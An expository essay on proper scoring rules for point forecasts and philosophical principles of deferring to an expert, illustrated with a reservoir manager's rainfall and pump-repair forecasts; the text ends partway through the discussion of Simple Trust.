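# Scoring forecasts of continuous quantities when the forecaster defers to an expert

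## Estimates, losses and what it means to defer

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast against the eventual outcome. Meteorologists developed the first ones to check weather forecasts. Economists now use them to draw out people's beliefs, and public forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgement Open use them to grade their users, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The standard theory assumes a lone forecaster who holds an opinion and has to decide whether to state it. Many forecasters, however, know of somebody better informed and can report that person's number instead of their own.

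Suppose a reservoir manager must state in December how many centimetres of rain will fall at her gauge over the coming year. A year later, the water authority will read the gauge and grade her figure. A climatologist who has access to ocean-temperature records and knows much more about rainfall than she does will also publish a figure for the same gauge. Should she promise now to submit whatever he publishes? If his figure comes out before her deadline, should she copy it? These questions are similar but can have different answers.

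### Probability, expectation and median

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the manager thinks only three annual totals are possible: 40 cm, 50 cm and 90 cm. Her probability for each total is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident she is in it, and the three probabilities add up to 1. They are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively.

Her expectation, or mean, is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, which gives 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 54 cm. She does not expect 54 cm in the everyday sense, because she is certain the gauge will show a different value. The median is the value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it, which here is 50 cm. The 20% chance of 90 cm pulls the mean above the median. The difference matters because some ways of grading favour the mean and others favour the median.

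The probability of an event is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Deference Done Better*, a philosophical paper on when to rely on an expert. If the manager's probability for more than 60 cm of rain is 0.2, her expectation of the corresponding quantity is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. So whatever holds for estimates of quantities in general also holds for probabilities.

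A conditional expectation is the expectation someone has on the supposition that some further fact holds. Suppose the manager thinks that the climatologist will publish either 45 or 62, and that his figure and the rain go together as follows, in chances out of a hundred:

| Rain over the year | He publishes 45 | He publishes 62 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 50 cm | 15 | 25 | 40 |
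| 90 cm | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If he publishes 62, only the fifty chances in that column remain, and her expectation becomes 0.1 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 65 cm. If he publishes 45, her expectation becomes 43 cm. She evidently thinks he is a little too cautious, because her expectation is further from 54 than his estimate in both cases.

X is the unknown quantity, and y is the outcome that the gauge eventually shows. The manager's own estimate m is her expectation of X before she sees the expert's number, so m = 54. The expert's estimate R is the expert's expectation of X. R is uncertain to the manager until she sees its value, r. Her expectation of X given that value is E[X | R = r], so E[X | R = 62] = 65. The symbol t is any fixed threshold on the same scale, as in "R is at least t".

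### Losses and strictly proper rules

A loss L(x, y) is the penalty for reporting x when the outcome is y, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery instead gives higher scores to better forecasts, while most recent work uses penalties. The most familiar loss for a single number is squared error, (x − y)². For a report of 54, the loss is 16 if the gauge shows 50 and 1,296 if it shows 90.

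The manager cannot know her loss in advance, but she can calculate its expected value. Before she hears from the climatologist, a report of x has an expected loss of 344 + (x − 54)² under squared error. The 344 is the variance of X, the average squared distance between X and its mean, and no choice of x can reduce it. The (x − 54)² is the expected loss added by reporting something other than the mean, 54. Reporting 50 instead of 54 would raise her expected loss from 344 to 360.

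If the authority instead uses absolute error, the distance between x and y, a report of 54 has an expected loss of 14.4 and a report of 50 has an expected loss of 12. A manager who truthfully reported her mean of 54 would therefore have a higher expected loss than if she had reported 50.

Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss has exactly one best report, the one that matches their belief. A rule that gave every report the same penalty would be proper, since the truth would do no worse than anything else, but it would not be strictly proper because forecasters would have no reason to tell the truth. Waghmare and Ziegel define the notion for forecasters who report an entire probability distribution. For a forecaster who reports one number, a loss is strictly proper for the mean if its expected value is lowest only when the report equals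 the forecaster's expectation. Squared error meets this condition, as do the other members of a large family of losses that share a known form, but absolute error does not.

The guarantee usually assumes that forecasters care about their expected payoff and not about how much it varies. *Dual Scoring*, a note in economic theory, describes the rules as incentives for such "rational, risk-neutral agents". A manager who keeps her job only if she beats a rival has other incentives, so strict propriety does not guarantee that she will report honestly.

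### Brier, de Finetti and Savage

These rules solve an old problem in weather offices, which Brier (1950), of the U.S. Weather Bureau, described in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system" because working out how various forecasts would affect the grade is often easier than working out the weather.

His remedy applies to forecasts that give a probability to each of several categories. On each occasion, take the difference between each category's probability and 1 (if that category occurred) or 0 (if it did not), square the differences and add them up, then average over the occasions. The result runs from 0 for perfect forecasting to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong category every time. Ten actual rain forecasts in Brier's paper came to 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so somebody with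 no ability to tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 0.3 each time, for a score of 0.42. Somebody who said 0.2 each time, perhaps from long-run climate records, would have scored 0.44. (The modern Brier score for a yes-or-no event is usually (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability, which is half of Brier's figure.)

That comparison covers only a forecaster who repeats the same forecast. Brier correctly added that his score also encourages unbiased probabilities in each separate case, but he did not derive this. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

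The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at squared error through his work on the foundations of probability. He wanted to determine a person's "previsions", their estimates of uncertain quantities, from something the person does. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe his two methods in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. In the first, the person names a price for a bet, and an opponent then chooses which side to take and the size of the stake. De Finetti came to dislike this method because the person may adjust the price according to what they think the opponent believes. In the second, there is no opponent. The person states a number for each quantity and incurs a squared-error loss, and they minimise their expected loss only by stating their expectation of each quantity.

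Squared error also reveals inconsistent estimates. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.5, which add up to more than 1. Their total loss is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Reports of 0.6 and 0.4 would give losses of 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. De Finetti showed that whenever an opponent could exploit a set of probabilities through bets, some other set has a lower loss in every possible case. According to Schervish and colleagues, he said he had "invented" this scoring rule, which others name after Brier.

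The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to a general class of strictly proper rules that includes squared error, in a 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities and expectations. The paper appeared that December, a month after Savage's death, and grew out of at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti, as Sono (2006) relates in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese study of its closing section.

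### Delegating, copying and scoring a group

Deferring to somebody can mean letting them make a decision or adopting their opinion. Dorst and colleagues start from the first sense. On their view, a person defers to an expert when they would prefer to have the expert's opinions settle any choice they face, which the paper compares to giving the expert power of attorney. They also note that most deference is limited in scope. People defer to a meteorologist about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. When only a single quantity X is at issue, all that matters is how far the forecaster trusts the expert on X.

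Delegating means committing in advance to report whatever the expert's estimate turns out to be. In December, the manager can choose between submitting m and submitting R. Under squared error, submitting m has an expected loss of 344. If she delegates, her expected loss is 434 if the expert publishes 62 and 25 if he publishes 45. The two are equally likely, so delegating has an expected loss of 229.5 and is the better plan. It would also be better under any other loss that is strictly proper for the mean, because her beliefs satisfy what Dorst and colleagues call total trust. This means that, for every threshold t, her expectation of X is at least t given that R is at least t, and at most t given that R is at most t.

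Copying means reporting the expert's number unaltered after seeing it. Suppose the climatologist has published 62, and the manager's expectation is now 65. Reporting 65 has an expected squared loss of 425, while reporting 62 has an expected squared loss of 434, so she should not copy him. In December, however, she would have been right to commit to reporting his number if the only alternative was her own 54.

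This is consistent because the alternative to his number in December was an estimate made without knowing it, whereas once she has seen the number, the alternative is an estimate that takes into account both the number and everything she knows about his habits.

Someone can also defer to an expert who overstates her confidence without adopting her exact estimate. *Local Trust*, an essay that draws on the work of Dorst and his co-authors, describes a forecaster, Alice, whose confidence in rain is always 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent. Someone who starts out 40 per cent confident of rain, and has to choose before hearing her forecast, would rather let Alice decide whether to take a bet on it, whatever the stakes. After hearing that Alice is 75 per cent confident, the same person settles on 70 per cent.

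The advantage over copying can be small. Compared with the best report, repeating the climatologist's published 62 adds 9 points to the manager's expected loss, while staying at 54 adds 121. Someone who trusts an expert but doesn't know how to correct the expert's number may lose very little by repeating it.

Scoring a group raises a different problem for the person who collects the forecasts. Suppose ten managers forecast the same gauge, each with an expected squared error of 100, and their errors are independent with mean zero. The average of their forecasts has an expected squared error of only 10. If nine managers had copied the tenth, the average would be the tenth's forecast, with an expected squared error of 100. Each manager's own expected loss is 100 in both cases, so grading them one at a time will not, on average, reveal the difference. Whether the scoring rule should reflect it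 depends on what the authority wants the forecasts for.

### What an honest report is

An honest report is the forecaster's expectation given everything they know, including any expert's number they have seen. The manager's honest report is 54 before the climatologist publishes, 65 if she has seen him publish 62, and 43 if she has seen him publish 45.

Her honest answer is what she believes when she submits, even if others have influenced it. She formed the estimate of 54 by herself, but by January she no longer believes it, so it is no longer her honest answer. A loss that is strictly proper for the mean gives her a reason to report her current belief, but it offers no reward for having reached that belief alone. An authority that wants the managers' separate opinions has to collect them before the climatologist publishes.

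An honest report can also be the same as a copied one. If the manager had thought the climatologist's figures were exactly right on average, she would have expected 62 after seeing his 62, and nobody could tell from the number alone whether she had thought about it. Honest reporting also doesn't guarantee a smaller loss than copying in a particular year. If the gauge reads 50, her report of 65 has a loss of 225, while copying his 62 would have given a loss of 144.

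## Scoring rules that reward reporting the mean

The manager's expected squared error for the rain gauge, 344 + (x − 54)², is one case of a general rule. For any belief with mean m and a finite variance, the miss x − X is the sum of x − m, which is a known number, and m − X, which is uncertain, so

(x − X)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − X) + (m − X)².

Taking expectations removes the middle term, because m − X is zero on average. The last term becomes the variance, which does not depend on her report. Her expected loss is therefore (x − m)² plus the variance, and x = m is the only report that minimises it.

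Some quantities have such long tails that the variance is infinite. Every report then has an infinite expected loss, so squared error no longer favors one report over another. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) therefore claims strictness for squared error only among beliefs with a finite variance. Subtracting y² from the loss fixes the problem. This leaves x² − 2xy, whose expected value x² − 2xm is finite and lowest at x = m. The subtraction doesn't affect which report is best, because y² is the same whatever she reports.

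### One belief, four losses

A pump at the reservoir has failed, and the manager must forecast how many hours the repair will take. She gives a probability of 0.4 to a loose fitting (1 hour), 0.4 to a worn seal (2 hours) and 0.2 to a cracked shaft (12 hours). Her mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.6 hours. The table shows her expected loss for four reports under four common scoring rules. Percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome, and logarithms are natural.

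| Report (hours) | Squared error | Absolute error | Squared error of logarithms | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 17.8 | 3.36 | 1.084 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 2.40 | 0.834 | 0.57 |
| 2.17 | 19.9 | 2.50 | 0.828 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 24.6 | 2.60 | 1.427 | 0.38 |

The lowest figure in each column is on the diagonal, so each of the four losses gives her a reason to report a different number, even though her belief is the same throughout.

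Under absolute error, raising the report by a minute adds a minute to the loss if the repair is shorter than the report and removes a minute if it is longer. If she reports 2 hours, a small increase would raise her loss with probability 0.8, and a small decrease would raise it with probability 0.6. So she should stay at 2 hours, her median.

For the squared error of logarithms, the proof above applies to log X instead of X. The best logarithm to report is the mean of the logarithms, 0.4 × log 1 + 0.4 × log 2 + 0.2 × log 12 = 0.774, so the best number to report is 2.17. This is the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary mean unless the forecaster is certain of the outcome. People often take logarithms so that one huge outcome does not dominate the grade, but then the forecaster's mean is no longer the best report.

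Percentage error pushes the report down further because a miss on the 12-hour repair counts only a twelfth as much as the same miss on a 1-hour repair. Gneiting proves that multiplying a loss by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same effect on the best report as multiplying the forecaster's probabilities by that weight and rescaling them to add up to 1. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/12, the manager's probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 become about 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03, which give a median of 1 hour.

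Gneiting also showed that dividing the miss by the report instead of the outcome has the effect of multiplying each probability by its outcome and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. Her best report is the median under these new probabilities, 12 hours. Changing the denominator has therefore moved her best report from the shortest repair she thinks possible to the longest. Squaring the percentage error, with the outcome as the denominator, doesn't make the mean her best report either. Her best report is then about 1.23 hours.

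### Stating the loss or the feature in advance

Gneiting shows how badly this can mislead someone comparing forecasters. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and graded three forecasters on them. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and reports the true mean each day. The "optimist" reports 5 every day, and the "pessimist" reports 0.05.

The statistician knows everything there is to know about the day in question, while the pessimist and the optimist know nothing about it. She easily does best under squared error, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist's loss is slightly lower than hers under absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and about one eighteenth of hers under percentage error. When the error is divided by the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist's loss is lower than hers,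 0.87 to 0.97.

Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge but also learns the loss beforehand and reports whatever minimises its expected value. This forecaster ties with the statistician under squared error and beats all three under the other losses. (Under percentage error he does so by reporting practically zero every day, which says a lot about percentage error.)

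Gneiting concludes that a request for a single number makes sense only if the person asking either discloses the loss in advance or asks for a specific feature of the forecaster's belief, such as the mean or the median, and grades with a loss that fits it. He accepts the use of several measures of accuracy, which forecasting handbooks recommend, provided they all fit the same feature. A competition that uses losses for different features should let people submit a different number for each feature.

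In four surveys of businesses that Gneiting collected, the share of respondents using percentage error was 9% in 1982 and between 44% and 52% in the three published from 1995 to 2007. He says that percentage error tends to favor forecasts that are much too low. He also quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that surveys usually ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may answer with a mean and others with a median.

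A manager who is graded by absolute error and wants to rely on an expert should want the expert's median. The expert's estimate R is an expectation, so any argument for reporting it must assume a loss that is strictly proper for the mean.

### The general form

Savage's family of losses for the mean, which includes squared error, follows a single formula. Take a function φ that is strictly convex, which means that its graph curves upwards everywhere, so that a straight line touching it at one point lies below it at all others. Write φ′(x) for its slope at x. The loss is

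L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

L(x, y) is the height of the curve φ above its tangent line at the report x, measured at the outcome y. It is zero when the report is exactly right and positive otherwise. Mathematicians call L a Bregman function, after Lev Bregman.

To see why the mean is the best report, take the expected value of the loss. Since the expectation of X is m, a report of x has an expected loss of

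E[φ(X)] − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x).

A report of m has an expected loss of E[φ(X)] − φ(m). Subtracting this from the expected loss of reporting x gives φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x), which is L(x, m). So reporting x instead of the mean raises the expected loss by the loss x would have if the outcome were exactly m. Because φ is strictly convex, this increase is positive whenever x differs from m. The argument works because the outcome enters the loss only through φ(y), which does not depend on the report, and through y multiplied by a number that the report fixes. The expected value of that product depends on the forecaster's belief only through its mean.

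Three choices of φ cover most practical uses. The last two require a positive quantity.

| φ(x) | Loss L(x, y) | Report 1, outcome 2 | Report 10, outcome 11 | Report 10, outcome 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | (x − y)² | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| x log x | y log(y/x) − y + x | 0.386 | 0.048 | 3.86 |
| −log x | y/x − log(y/x) − 1 | 0.307 | 0.005 | 0.307 |

The loss from φ = x² depends only on the distance between report and outcome, so a one-hour miss gives the same loss for a short repair as for a long one. The loss from φ = −log x depends only on the ratio of outcome to report, so reporting half the outcome gives a loss of 0.307 at any scale. The loss from φ = x log x lies between these two, and for small misses it is roughly the squared miss divided by twice the report. Converting every report and outcome from hours to minutes multiplies squared error by 3,600 and the x log x loss by 60, but does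 not change the −log x loss.

Someone who dislikes squared error because large outcomes dominate it can therefore use a loss based on ratios that still rewards reporting the mean. For the pump, all three losses have their lowest expected value at a forecast of 3.6 hours, but percentage error and the squared error of logarithms do not.

The −log x loss is asymmetric. It is 0.307 when the report is half the outcome and 0.193 when the report is twice the outcome. Savage showed that squared error and its multiples are the only losses in the family that stay the same when the report and outcome are swapped. They are also the only ones that depend solely on the difference between the two.

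The choice of φ can affect what a forecaster should report only when she cannot report her mean. Suppose the manager's mean is still 3.6 hours, but she must submit either 2 or 5.4. By the formula L(x, m), the extra expected loss under squared error is 2.56 for a report of 2 and 3.24 for a report of 5.4, so she should submit 2. The corresponding losses are 0.52 and 0.34 under the x log x loss, and 0.21 and 0.07 under the −log x loss, so under either of these she should submit 5.4. Waghmare and Ziegel similarly note that proper rules for forecasts of whole distributions can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

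A forecaster faces this kind of choice when she decides in advance whether to use her own estimate or an expert's. Finding an answer that holds for every loss in the family requires a way to handle all the losses at once.

### Thresholds

The whole family comes from one simple ingredient. Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results*, derives this result from strict propriety in a few steps, given below in terms of losses.

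Pick a number t and two possible outcomes, k below it and r above it. A forecaster who gives r a probability of (t − k)/(r − k), and k the rest, has a mean of exactly t. Her expected loss must then be lowest at a report of t, so its slope there is zero. Write L′(t, y) for the rate at which the loss changes with the report, at a report of t and an outcome of y. The condition is

(r − t) L′(t, k) + (t − k) L′(t, r) = 0,

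which rearranges to L′(t, k)/(t − k) = L′(t, r)/(t − r).

So the slope divided by the signed distance t − y is the same for k and r. Two outcomes on the same side of t must also share this ratio, because each shares it with any outcome on the other side. The ratio therefore depends only on t, and we write it as λ(t). It is never negative, because under a proper loss, moving a report away from the outcome cannot reduce the penalty.

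The loss is zero when the report equals the outcome. Adding up the slopes (t − y)λ(t) on the way from the outcome y to the report x gives the loss at x, and turning the limits round gives the usual way of writing it:

L(x, y) = ∫ₓʸ (y − t) λ(dt).

Here λ(dt) is the weight on a small interval around t, which is λ(t)dt in the smooth case. If the report is above the outcome, the integral runs downwards, which flips its sign. Since y − t is also negative, the loss is still positive.

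Integration by parts connects this to Savage's form. If λ(t) is the second derivative φ″(t), then

∫ₓʸ (y − t) φ″(t) dt = −(y − x)φ′(x) + φ(y) − φ(x),

which is the Bregman loss. The weight is 2 everywhere for squared error, 1/t for φ = x log x and 1/t² for φ = −log x. This explains the behaviour in the table above, because the last two put most of their weight on small values, where an hour is a large proportion of the total.

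The integral is a weighted sum of simple losses, one for each threshold t. The threshold loss at t is |y − t| if t lies between the report and the outcome y, and zero otherwise. It penalises a report only for being on the wrong side of t, by an amount that depends on the outcome's distance from t, not the report's. If the report is 2 hours and the outcome is 12, each threshold t between them has a loss of 12 − t. Plotted against t, these losses form a triangle with base 10, height 10 and area 50. Squared error gives every threshold a weight of 2, so the total is 2 × 50 = 100 = (12 − 2)².

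In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) derive the same weighted sum from Savage's form and interpret each threshold loss as an investment decision with a fixed cost of t and an uncertain revenue of y. The manager with the broken pump faces a similar decision. Suppose each hour without the pump costs the reservoir £100, and she can hire a replacement that starts at once for a flat £300, the cost of three hours without a pump. She hires it if her forecast is above 3. If the repair then takes 1 hour, she has wasted £200, or two hours' worth. If she does not hire it and the repair takes 12 hours, she has lost £900, or nine hours' worth. The threshold loss at 3 is what her decision cost her compared with knowing the repair time in advance.

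Given her probabilities, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 hours' worth if she hires and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if she doesn't. She should hire, so a report of 3.6 is better than the median of 2. At a price of five hours' worth, the expected loss is 2.8 if she hires and 1.4 if she doesn't, so she should not hire.

Whatever the repair time X, the loss from hiring minus the loss from not hiring is t − X, so the difference between the expected losses is always t − m. In the example, this gives 1.2 − 1.8 = 3 − 3.6 at the threshold of 3 and 2.8 − 1.4 = 5 − 3.6 at the threshold of 5. Which choice has the lower expected loss therefore depends only on whether her mean is above or below the threshold.

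A report of the mean is on the right side of every threshold, so it is a best report under each threshold loss and any weighted sum of them. A rule with only a few thresholds is not strict. If the authority graded the manager only at thresholds 3 and 5, for example, reports of 3.2, 3.6 and 4.9 would all have the same expected loss. The rule is strict only if every interval, however short, has positive weight. Any report other than the mean is then on the wrong side of the weighted thresholds between it and the mean.

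Ehm and colleagues conclude that if one forecast does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well under every loss in the family. This result is useful later for comparing a forecaster with an expert.

According to Campbell-Moore, Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper loss for the probability of an event has the integral form. In 2014, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used a formula inspired by Savage to show that losses of this form are also strictly proper for estimates of quantities in general. Answering a question from Jason Konek, Campbell-Moore proved the converse, that every strictly proper loss for estimates has this form. Dorst and colleagues rely on the converse in their theorem about deference.

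### Conditions on the theorems

That every loss of Savage's form is proper for the mean needs hardly any assumptions. As Gneiting states the result, it is also strictly proper if φ is strictly convex, for every belief under which X and φ(X) both have finite expectations. The opposite claim, that no other losses will do, depends on some regularity. Gneiting's version assumes that:

- the loss is never negative, and is zero when the report equals the outcome;
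- it changes continuously with the report;
- its slope in the report exists and is continuous wherever report and outcome differ.

Campbell-Moore assumes that losses are finite and absolutely continuous in the report. Absolute continuity roughly means that one can recover the loss by adding up its slopes, as the derivation above does. Campbell-Moore conjectures that this assumption is unnecessary, since Schervish did not need it for probabilities. The weight λ must be finite on every bounded interval.

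φ can have corners. At a corner, φ′ is the slope of a line that touches the curve there from below, and λ has a point mass. Ehm and colleagues note that if φ is flat up to t and then rises with slope 1, it yields only the threshold loss at t.

Campbell-Moore also restricts reports to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, and the theorem does need this restriction. If everybody agrees that the repair will take between 1 and 12 hours, the authority can use squared error for reports inside that range and a flat penalty of 1,000 for any report outside it. This rule is still strictly proper for the mean, because nobody's mean lies outside the range, but it is not a weighted sum of threshold losses for reports outside it. This hardly matters in practice, because no sensible forecaster would submit such a report.

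Under the x log x and −log x losses, the penalty for a positive outcome grows without limit as the report approaches zero. This is tolerable for a quantity that is always positive, such as the time a repair takes. But some quantities can be exactly zero, such as the rain on a given day, and the −log x loss is undefined when the outcome is zero. Squared error avoids both problems, as does the loss from φ(x) = eˣ, which also works for negative quantities and puts more weight on high thresholds than on low ones.

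### What a single number can elicit

A feature of a belief is elicitable if, under some loss function, the only best report is that feature. The mean is elicitable because it is the only best report under squared error. Gneiting traces the idea to unpublished work by Osband in 1985 and the term to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham.

Scoring rules can also elicit quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the median is the 0.5 quantile. To elicit the 0.9 quantile of the repair time, a scoring rule can impose a penalty of 0.9 for each hour by which the report is too low and 0.1 for each hour by which it is too high. At any report between 2 and 12, adding an hour increases the penalty by 0.1 with probability 0.8 and reduces it by 0.9 with probability 0.2. The expected reduction of 0.18 exceeds the expected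 increase of 0.08, so the manager should raise the report to 12.

Quantiles have their own general family of losses, built from an increasing function g instead of φ. Each loss penalizes the difference between g(x) and g(y), where x is the report and y is the outcome, at the same two rates. Changing the scale therefore doesn't change the best report. Taking logarithms moved the best report under squared error from 3.6 to 2.17, but under absolute error it stays at 2, because the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median.

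The Huber loss, popular among statisticians who worry about outliers, is one compromise between the two families. It squares small misses and grows linearly beyond a set limit. If the limit is 3 hours, the manager's best report is 2.25 hours, which is neither her mean nor her median. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) derives the general form of the losses that reward reporting this feature of the forecast distribution, with the losses for quantiles and for the mean as limiting cases. An authority that switches to such a loss to reduce the influence of the 12-hour repairs is asking the manager for a different quantity, even if it doesn't intend to.

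The variance is not elicitable, as a test that Gneiting credits to Osband shows. If an elicitable feature has the same value under two beliefs, it must keep that value under any mixture of them. This is because a report's expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of its expected losses under the two beliefs, so a report that is best under both is also best under the mixture. The mean passes this test, since mixing two beliefs with a mean of 3.6 gives a mean of 3.6. The variance is 0 for a forecaster who is certain that the repair will take 1 hour and for one who is certain that it will take 12, but it is 30.25 for a forecaster who thinks the two times equally likely. A loss that made 0 the best report for the two certain forecasters would also make it a best report for the uncertain one.

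An authority can avoid the problem by asking for the expectations of X and X², grading each report by squared error, and subtracting the square of the first from the second. The manager would report 3.6 and 30.8, so her variance is 30.8 − 3.6² = 17.84. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) states the general result that the expectation of any function of X is elicitable, using a Bregman loss applied to that function of the outcome.

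Some features are harder to elicit. Banks, for example, measure risk by conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, and Gneiting proves that no loss for a single number elicits it. Forecasters who report a whole probability distribution are scored with a different kind of loss, which does not require anyone to choose a feature first.

### Where strict propriety stops

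Strict propriety concerns only expected loss, so a bonus can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the manager loses her bonus whenever her squared error for the pump exceeds 1. Any report from 1 to 2 hours gives her an 80% chance of keeping it. Reporting her mean, 3.6 hours, gives her no chance, because it is more than an hour away from every repair time she thinks possible. The penalty is still based on squared error, but the bonus turns it into a different loss. Dislike of risk has a similar but milder effect. If her discomfort grows with the square of the penalty, her best report is about 5.5 hours, because she gives up some accuracy on the likely repairs to reduce the penalty from the unlikely one.

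The forecaster must also have no interest in what people do with her figure. Suppose each extra hour in the forecast is worth b to her, in the same units as the penalty, perhaps because a longer forecast brings more help. She then minimises (x − m)² − bx, and her best report is m + b/2. With b = 1 she reports 4.1 hours instead of 3.6. Multiplying the penalty by ten lowers her report to 3.65 hours, but no multiple, however large, removes the distortion completely.

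Small exaggerations barely raise the expected loss under any smooth loss function. Reporting 3.7 instead of 3.6, for example, adds 0.01 to an expected squared error of 17.84. Even a slight outside interest, laziness or a liking for round numbers can outweigh that increase.

A stake in the outcome can give the manager a reason to misreport. Suppose she pays a fine for every hour that the pump is out of action. If she minimises the sum of her expected fine and expected penalty, her best report is still 3.6, because her report doesn't affect the fine. If she also dislikes risk, she reports a higher number to reduce her penalty in the case of a 12-hour repair, when her fine would be largest.

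The theory fails more seriously if she can affect the repair itself. A manager who has reported 3.6 hours and finds only a loose fitting can tell the crew to make the repair last 3.6 hours. Her squared error will then be zero, but the reservoir will have gone without its pump for 2.6 hours longer than necessary.

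## Principles of deference, from Reflection to total trust

A loss that is strictly proper for the mean gives the reservoir manager a reason to report what she expects, but it doesn't determine what she should expect when someone better informed also has an opinion. Philosophers have tried to say what a person must believe about an expert to count as deferring to that expert. Their proposals are conditions on the person's probabilities, so anyone can test them on cases with two or three possibilities, and most fail at least one such test.

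p(A) is the manager's probability that an event A happens, and P(A) is the expert's. The manager is uncertain about P, as she is about the estimate R. "The expert" is a description, like "the tallest person in the room". Suppose the water authority employs two climatologists, Ana and Ben, and the expert is whichever of them is better informed about the coming year. The manager knows what each of them thinks but not which of them is the expert, and neither Ana nor Ben is sure either. The expert need not be a person. Dorst and colleagues also apply the description to someone's current evidence and to objective chances.

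### Reflection

The standard theory of deference starts from Reflection. For every event A, and every set of probabilities q that the expert might have,

p(A | P = q) = q(A).

If the manager learns that the expert gives a wet year a probability of 0.3, she should give it 0.3 too. This fits the everyday idea that deferring to people means thinking what they think.

Reflection breaks down when the expert may be modest. Suppose Ana is 70% confident that she is better informed than Ben, while Ben is only 40% confident that she is. If the manager supposes that the expert's opinions are Ana's, then Ana must be the expert, because Ben's opinions differ from hers. Under that supposition, the manager's probability that Ana is the expert must be 1, but Reflection requires it to equal Ana's own probability, 0.7.

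A modest expert with opinions q gives P = q a probability below 1. But everybody's probability for P = q conditional on P = q is 1. So nobody who gives a modest candidate any chance of being the expert can satisfy Reflection, however slight the candidate's self-doubt.

A defender of Reflection could reply that a true expert would have no such doubts. Dorst, in *Evidence*, argues that even an ideally rational person must sometimes have them. Two colleagues look at the same pair of spoons, and one of them is confident that the top spoon is longer. Then she learns that the other is not. If she had been certain that their shared evidence supported confidence, she would have put her colleague's doubt down to a mistake and ignored it. Most philosophers think she should become less confident, and in that case she cannot have been certain what the evidence supported. (A minority hold that someone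 who has read the evidence correctly should not budge.)

Objective chances can be modest too. On theories that trace back to David Hume, today's chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, so today's chances may give some probability to a future in which they would have been different.

### New Reflection and the anti-expert

The manager's supposition that Ana is the expert is information that Ana herself lacks. The philosophers Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga therefore proposed that one should adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning the same thing. This is New Reflection:

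p(A | P = q) = q(A | P = q).

New Reflection removes the contradiction. If Ana learned that she was the expert, she would be certain of it, just as the manager is when she supposes that Ana is the expert. When the expert has no self-doubt, learning that she is the expert adds nothing, so New Reflection is the same as Reflection.

But New Reflection puts almost no limits on what the manager thinks of the expert's actual opinions. Suppose Ana and Ben are both too humble, so that each is 80% confident that the other is the expert, and the manager thinks the two are equally likely to be the expert. Whoever the expert is, that person is 80% confident of the wrong answer. The manager still satisfies New Reflection, because Ana and Ben would each be certain of being the expert if they learned that they were.

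Suppose the manager is offered an even bet of £1 on which of them is the expert. If she chooses for herself, she expects to break even. If she lets the expert choose, she is certain to lose £1, because Ana would bet on Ben and Ben would bet on Ana. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert an anti-expert. A principle that counts the manager as deferring here omits something that deference requires.

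Another way to weaken Reflection is to require only that one's probability match one's expectation of the expert's:

p(A) = E[P(A)].

The anti-expert also passes this test. The manager's expectation of the expert's probability that Ana is the expert is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is her own probability. The average of the expert's possible opinions does not show whether the high ones occur when the proposition is true.

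Matching also excludes experts who deserve trust. Suppose instead that Ana is 90% confident that she is the expert and Ben is 80% confident that he is. Whichever of them is the expert is closer to the truth than the manager, who is at 50%, so the manager should be glad to let the expert bet for her. But her expectation of the expert's probability for Ana is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, not the 0.5 that matching requires.

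### Simple Trust

Dorst's own proposal starts from bounds instead of exact values. Simple Trust requires that, for every event A and every threshold t,

p(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Given that the expert is at least 80% confident of a wet year, the manager should be at least 80% confident of it. The same principle covers low probabilities, because an expert who is at most 20% confident of a wet year is at least 80% confident that the year won't be wet.

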